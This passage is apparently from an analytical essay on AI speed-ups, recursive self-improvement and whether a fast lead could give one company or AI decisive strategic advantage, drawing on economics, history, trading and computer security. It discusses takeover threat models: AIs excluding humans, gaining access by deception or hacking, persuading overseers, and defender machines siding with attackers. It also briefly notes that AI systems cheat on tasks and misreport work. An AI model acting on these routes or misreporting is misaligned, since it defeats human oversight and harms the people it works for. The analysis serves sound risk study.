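There are good reasons to distrust both numbers. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed. They also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

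The first result, an elasticity of 2.58, is less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89. They describe this as similar to the main result, but it is below the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible.

The dispute depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size teaches them as much as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and think faster research might improve these predictions. They call the evidence on computing power mixed.

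### Training runs and missing data

Training AI models takes time, as experiments do. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more, but in their calculation the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks. If every doubling needed a three-month training run, progress could be at most one and a half times as fast as at 4.5 months per doubling.

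A company might fit several doublings into one training run, or keep improving the same model without retraining it from scratch. More efficient training would also take less time to reach a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues think it's unclear how much any of these methods can help, and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

Training data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have reduced their dependence on such text by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that a computer can confirm are correct. This method suits AI research quite well, since a program can often check whether a change improved a model. It suits biology less well, because checking a result may require a laboratory.

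Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and others in which AI research can still explode if automation spreads fast enough through both hardware and software research. The model shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will matter.

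### How far the loop had closed by 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the work at AI companies. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figures: the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

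These are the company's own figures, and they measure the share of work done by machines, not the speed of the research. By Amdahl's law, if machines did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. AI tools also help people with much of the other 74%, so the true gain could be larger. But if programmers were already waiting for experiments to finish, it could be smaller.

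The systems also have weaknesses that matter for research. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in July 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues set out a test for whether the loop can sustain itself. The loop passes if AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more human labour, computing power or other outside resources. Chan and colleagues, who cite that work, conclude that the gains from automation had not yet reached the necessary level, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

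Outsiders would find it hard to tell when a company had crossed that line. In Ord's example, an AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Many economists' models would treat this as the start of a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would never become infinite, though it would be about 310 times higher after a year.

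He therefore suggests that governments ask AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide their spending among researchers, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures could replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's study, that research always uses a third as much computing power as training.

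## Whether speed gives a strategic advantage

Suppose one company's machines get through the feedback loop a few months before its rivals' machines do. According to step 5 of the speed-up argument, the company, or the machines themselves, could then gain power over everyone else. In the strongest version of this claim, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination.

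In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats having a strategic advantage and using it as separate questions. A leader who used it could suppress every competitor and form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democracy, a tyranny or one dominant AI.

### Turning months into centuries

Leads in important technologies are usually short. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced for in the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and the first crewed spaceflights. The runner-up was 1 to 60 months behind. Four years passed between the first American atomic bomb and the first Soviet one, which wasn't long enough for the United States to dominate the world.

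A speed-up is supposed to make such leads far more valuable. If the leader's machines think faster than people and its rivals have only people, the lead in subjective time is the lead on the clock multiplied by the speed-up factor:

| Lead on the clock | At 50 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 days | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,700 years |
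| 1 month | 4 years | 83 years | 830 years | 83,000 years |
| 6 months | 25 years | 500 years | 5,000 years | 500,000 years |
| 49 months | 200 years | 4,100 years | 41,000 years | 4.1 million years |

Yudkowsky gave an extreme example in his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Several countries are racing to run human minds on computers, and one succeeds a day before the rest. Its emulated researchers start at 10,000 times human speed. After an hour, or about a year of their own time, they have raised their speed to 100,000 times human, and after another hour to a million. In the remaining 22 hours of their lead, they would do about 2,500 years of thinking.

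Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen. He set the story in a world that already has molecular nanotechnology (machines that can build almost anything atom by atom), so the researchers never have to wait for a chip factory. He also pointed out that if emulation came before fast computers, the first emulated minds might run at a hundredth of human speed, and a day's lead would be worth very little.

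The table assumes that rivals work at human speed until the day they catch up. If progress is more gradual, they will already have machines of their own, perhaps one generation older. If those machines do research 500 times faster than people, they would close a gap of six months' human research in less than nine hours. So a speed-up can lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on what is holding the follower back. A follower that has only done less research can catch up quickly, but one waiting for a factory or a government decision gains little from faster research.

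Bostrom shows how a lead could become decisive even when two projects overlap. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence while its rival's AI is still three months away from doing most of the work of improving itself. The lead stays at six months, but the difference in ability becomes enormous near the end because the AI improves so quickly in the last three months. A fixed wait in each round of improvement would slow that final burst.

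*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical cases to argue that one project could win even without a sudden burst. Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* offers an improved version, but recommends leaving the original out of a review of the year's posts.

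### The conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a fairly small advantage can be enough. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that groups of people have repeatedly used modest leads in science, technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. The conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, so a machine with a better or faster one should have a much larger advantage.

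Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for the online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that the Spanish must have had a decisive strategic advantage because they succeeded twice.

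Other readers objected that the Spanish had brought diseases to which they were largely immune, and that far more than a few hundred people fought on their side. The order of events in Mexico supports both objections. In the summer of 1520 Cortés already had steel, guns and horses, but he was driven out of the Aztec capital with heavy losses. Smallpox then swept through the city. When Cortés returned the next year, he had tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old Aztec enemy.

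Disease weakens the example, because the Spanish didn't plan the epidemics and an AI couldn't count on similar luck. It might try to cause an epidemic deliberately, but it would need laboratories or people to run them. The Spanish also had allies, but Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI would have help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge by the end. If so, the AI wouldn't need its own army, but it would have to find people with armies who wanted its help.

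Both conquests suggest that time to respond is valuable, though they tell us little about speed of thought, since Cortés thought no faster than the Aztec emperor. The Mapuche of southern Chile had longer to study the Spanish. They took up horses, learned to fight cavalry and kept most of their land for nearly three centuries. A much faster opponent could leave its victims no time to adapt like this.

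### Rivals with fast machines

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the value of faster computing, Anders Sandberg argues that speed matters only relative to something else, such as a disease, a competitor or a regulator. Speed is most valuable when the order of events matters, as when somebody invents a weapon before anyone has a defence against it. When order doesn't matter, finding an answer six months early only gives six months' more use of it.

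If one company's machines run at 10,000 times human speed and another's run at 5,000 times, both are far faster than humans, but the first company's are only twice as fast as the second's. In chess, a program running at twice its opponent's speed can expect to score about 60%, which would nearly always win a hundred-game match. But companies don't compete in a hundred separate games under fixed rules, and the slower one can look for allies or ask a government to step in.

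In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson questioned whether such gaps would grow large. He argued that the best firm in an industry usually stays close to the second best, because firms buy from one another, copy one another and share technical standards. Some of a firm's gains go to the suppliers it depends on, and its rivals catch up when information leaks.

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building computers. Engelbart's team developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, and amazed an audience of a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Yet the team never got far ahead of everyone else, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come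 from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson thought AI would develop in much the same way if progress came mostly from accumulating knowledge that many developers could share. He considered a project that found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its effectiveness. That would make it about a million times more effective, which he said would still be nowhere near enough to take over the world.

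Yudkowsky answered that dependence on others could disappear. He guessed that if a modern computer were sent back to 1950, its new owner couldn't use it to conquer the world, because making more computers takes a long chain of suppliers. A machine that could make all its own parts would be far more dangerous. He also complained that Hanson's models included more minds and cheaper minds, but never faster ones.

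So far the AI industry looks more like what Hanson described. AI companies buy their chips and electricity from other firms, and Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture about VP and VNP on the same day. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his argument is about machines that don't need outside suppliers, and none exist yet.

In a guest section of Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be worth ten trillion dollars, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time. A team whose thinking got 10,000 times faster would fall far short of this if even a tenth of its work consisted of waiting. A larger company would need a smaller increase, and today's AI companies have budgets many times what Christiano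 assumed.

One reader replied that a project wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal, or concentrate on a few targets such as the world's armies. Christiano thought a government was more likely to seize a rich AI company than the company was to steal from the rest of the world and get away with it, because war needs a lot of people and equipment.

Grace also pointed out that a model could do more useful work than all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because thousands of customers might be running copies of it for their own purposes.

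#### Machines against people

Even if all the machines ran at the same speed, humans would still be left behind. Yudkowsky thought it much easier to argue that no single AI would outpace the others than to argue that AIs as a group wouldn't outpace humans. If the machines had no built-in concern for humans, he expected them to agree to exclude the "statue-slow" humans.

Hanson disagreed. He argued that machines with conflicting interests would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and that they couldn't easily exterminate one group of owners without putting those institutions at risk. His argument is strongest if machines and people live under the same laws and the machines worry that they might be next to lose their rights. It is weaker if machines can reliably tell humans from machines and write a rule that applies only to humans, as people have often done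 to other groups of people.

Hanson also worried about the effects of the belief itself. He wrote that any new technology can look like a war that one side must win, and that once a powerful group thinks it is in such a war, the others may have to act as if they are too. Sandberg cites a model of teams racing to build the first transformative AI, where safety work slows each team down. In this model, the teams tend to neglect safety, and they take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are. So a race could do great damage even if winning it gave no one a decisive advantage.

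### Scientists and uranium plants

A fast mind that wants power over the physical world also needs factories, energy, money and people who will cooperate with it. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues this in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026). His example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Many of the world's best physicists worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos, but the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the project's nearly $2 billion cost. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

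The laboratory cost about $80 million and the plants about $1.6 billion. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and Bostrom notes that the vast majority were construction workers or building operators.

Cost isn't the same as time, and building the plants also took a great deal of thinking, since engineers had to invent ways to separate uranium on an industrial scale. A cleverer team might have found a cheaper method. But physicists who finished every calculation in an afternoon would still have needed the fissile material, and the plants didn't produce enough for the first bombs until the summer of 1945.

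The bomb also shows that even an extraordinary lead is hard to turn into domination. One member of Grace's reading group thought the United States could have conquered the world by attacking Soviet cities during its nuclear monopoly. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third said that a government wouldn't risk its own survival for an even chance of ruling the world, but an AI might. All of this is speculation, but the monopoly did end without the United States becoming a singleton.

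An agent can gain power without building anything. Luuk separates three sources of an agent's impact: what it can discover, what it already knows how to do, and what it has permission or access to control. Someone with enough control can do great harm with little intelligence. If a dangerous system already exists and needs only a single authorisation to be used, an AI might get that authorisation by deception or by breaking into a computer. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to that case, because the industrial work is already finished.

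An AI could also earn money and hire people, but they would still do construction work at human speed, and a large construction project is hard to hide. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any domestic project they thought was close to a breakthrough, or to sabotage a foreign one. An AI that needs as much electricity as a small town is easier to find and shut down than a project run by one programmer in a basement.

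### A race measured in milliseconds

Financial trading is a rare case in which economists have measured what a lead in speed is worth. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices should move together. When one moves first, a fast trader can make an almost riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one before the gap closes.

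The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Traders' heavy spending on speed had raised the speed needed to profit from a gap without making the gaps any larger.

The spending included a new cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster microwave links soon made it out of date. Light takes about eight milliseconds to make the round trip, so the firms were also running out of room for improvement.

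Sandberg reports estimates that a lead of one millisecond can still be worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. But rivals bought faster links too, so no lead lasted long. And however fast a firm was, it could take only the profit available from each price gap. Even a firm that won every race wouldn't have controlled the stock market, let alone anything outside it.

Human traders could not compete, because a person takes about a fifth of a second to react and a 7-millisecond price gap closes long before then. Machines got the profit because they were faster than people, but when firms' machines competed with each other, speed mostly moved the same profit back and forth between the firms.

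The comparison is limited because trading programs win these races with simple rules rather than deep thought. A mind running a million times faster than a person could fit almost two hours of thinking into a 7-millisecond gap, but if it used all that time, it would lose to a program that reacted in 6 milliseconds without thinking.

Budish and his colleagues proposed removing the value of tiny leads. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once instead of handling each one as it arrives. Orders that arrived a millisecond apart would count as simultaneous, and traders would have to compete on price. An exchange can do this because it makes the rules for everyone who trades there, but no one has that authority over competing governments.

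### Attacks on computers

Computer security suits a fast attacker much better than trading or bomb-making does, because the attacker and its targets are all programs and most actions get a response in a fraction of a second. Luuk counts rapid escalation through purely digital work as one of the main routes to a fast takeover.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. In 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the takeover in some of its attempts. Like a METR time horizon, this result shows what a model can do, not how fast it can do it. But if a model needed as much thinking as the expert, running at five times human speed would cut the 20 hours to four, and running at 56 times, the speed at which Cerebras was running GPT-5.6 Sol,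 would cut them to about 21 minutes.

At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking would take only seven seconds, and the network would cause most of the delay. If the attack needed a thousand exchanges with the target, one after another, and each took a tenth of a second, the waiting would add 100 seconds. The whole attack would take under two minutes, which is about 670 times faster than the expert rather than 10,000 times. Few security teams could respond in two minutes.

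Real companies often have defenders who may notice an unusual login or cut off a machine that behaves strangely, but the simulated network had none. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers, including access to their own source code and the chance to search it for weaknesses before anyone attacks.

Installing the fixes is often the slow part. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. Slammer had no intelligence and got so far because it spread faster than people could react. Most of the machines suffered no lasting damage, and administrators largely contained the worm within days.

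Faster AI on both sides needn't favour the attacker. If a company's own AI can find a weakness, write a fix, test it and install it within minutes, a fast attacker has little time to exploit it. But hospitals and power companies can't restart their equipment every time a fix is ready, so people will probably still delay some of the most important repairs.

Defenders can also slow attackers down on purpose. Luuk recommends giving software as few permissions as possible and requiring a physical step for dangerous actions. In his simulation, slow approvals removed much of the smarter agents' advantage. A person takes just as long to press a button however fast the attacker thinks, although the attacker may be able to talk them into pressing it.

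### Overseers who can't keep up

People who supervise fast machines face the same problem as people who defend against them. If a manager checks on an AI once an hour, the AI does about 50 hours of work between checks at 50 times human speed, and more than a year's work at 10,000 times.

Sandberg compares this to steering a boat. If the person at the helm reacts too slowly, each correction comes late and the boat swings from side to side. A controller that is fast enough to keep a system stable may suddenly do more harm than good if it falls behind. In his historical example, an empire can't hold a province that can prepare its defences faster than the capital can send an army.

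Some of these failures have already happened in markets. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur war of 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. A trader who stopped to check the message would have acted too late, and once the price was moving, it no longer made sense to act only on the truth. Exchanges use circuit-breakers, automatic rules that halt trading when prices move too far. Sandberg considers these a real example of oversight at machine speed, but warns that they stop only the events their designers described in advance and may create a false sense of security.

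Competition makes it hard to keep people involved in military decisions. A drone that waits for its pilot's judgement is slower than one that doesn't. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a phone call, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. A government that thinks its rival has handed such decisions to machines may feel it has to do the same, even if neither wanted to.

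People can have other machines do the supervising, since those would at least be fast enough. But then people have to trust these supervisors and may not be able to follow what they are checking. Governments can also set speed limits, as financial exchanges can, but a limit on one country's machines helps its rivals unless they accept the same limit.

### When speed would decide

Speed alone can settle a contest only if one side is fast enough to do what it needs to before the other can respond. Being twice as fast as a rival's machines is unlikely to be enough, but being fifty times as fast as people who meet once a week might be. The lead also has to last, because if a rival can copy the faster system in a month, the leader has only that month to use its advantage.

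The leader must also be able to reach its targets through software, or through people it can persuade. These targets could include bank accounts, computer networks and badly protected industrial controls, but not a weapon that nobody has built yet or one that people have kept off every network.

Finally, the attacker must face no defender of similar speed. While several companies sell models of similar ability, a lead in AI is less likely to meet this condition than the others, because the banks and governments an attacker might target can buy those models too. The condition would be easier to meet if one company kept its best system to itself for a year, or if the machines meant to defend people sided with the attacker.
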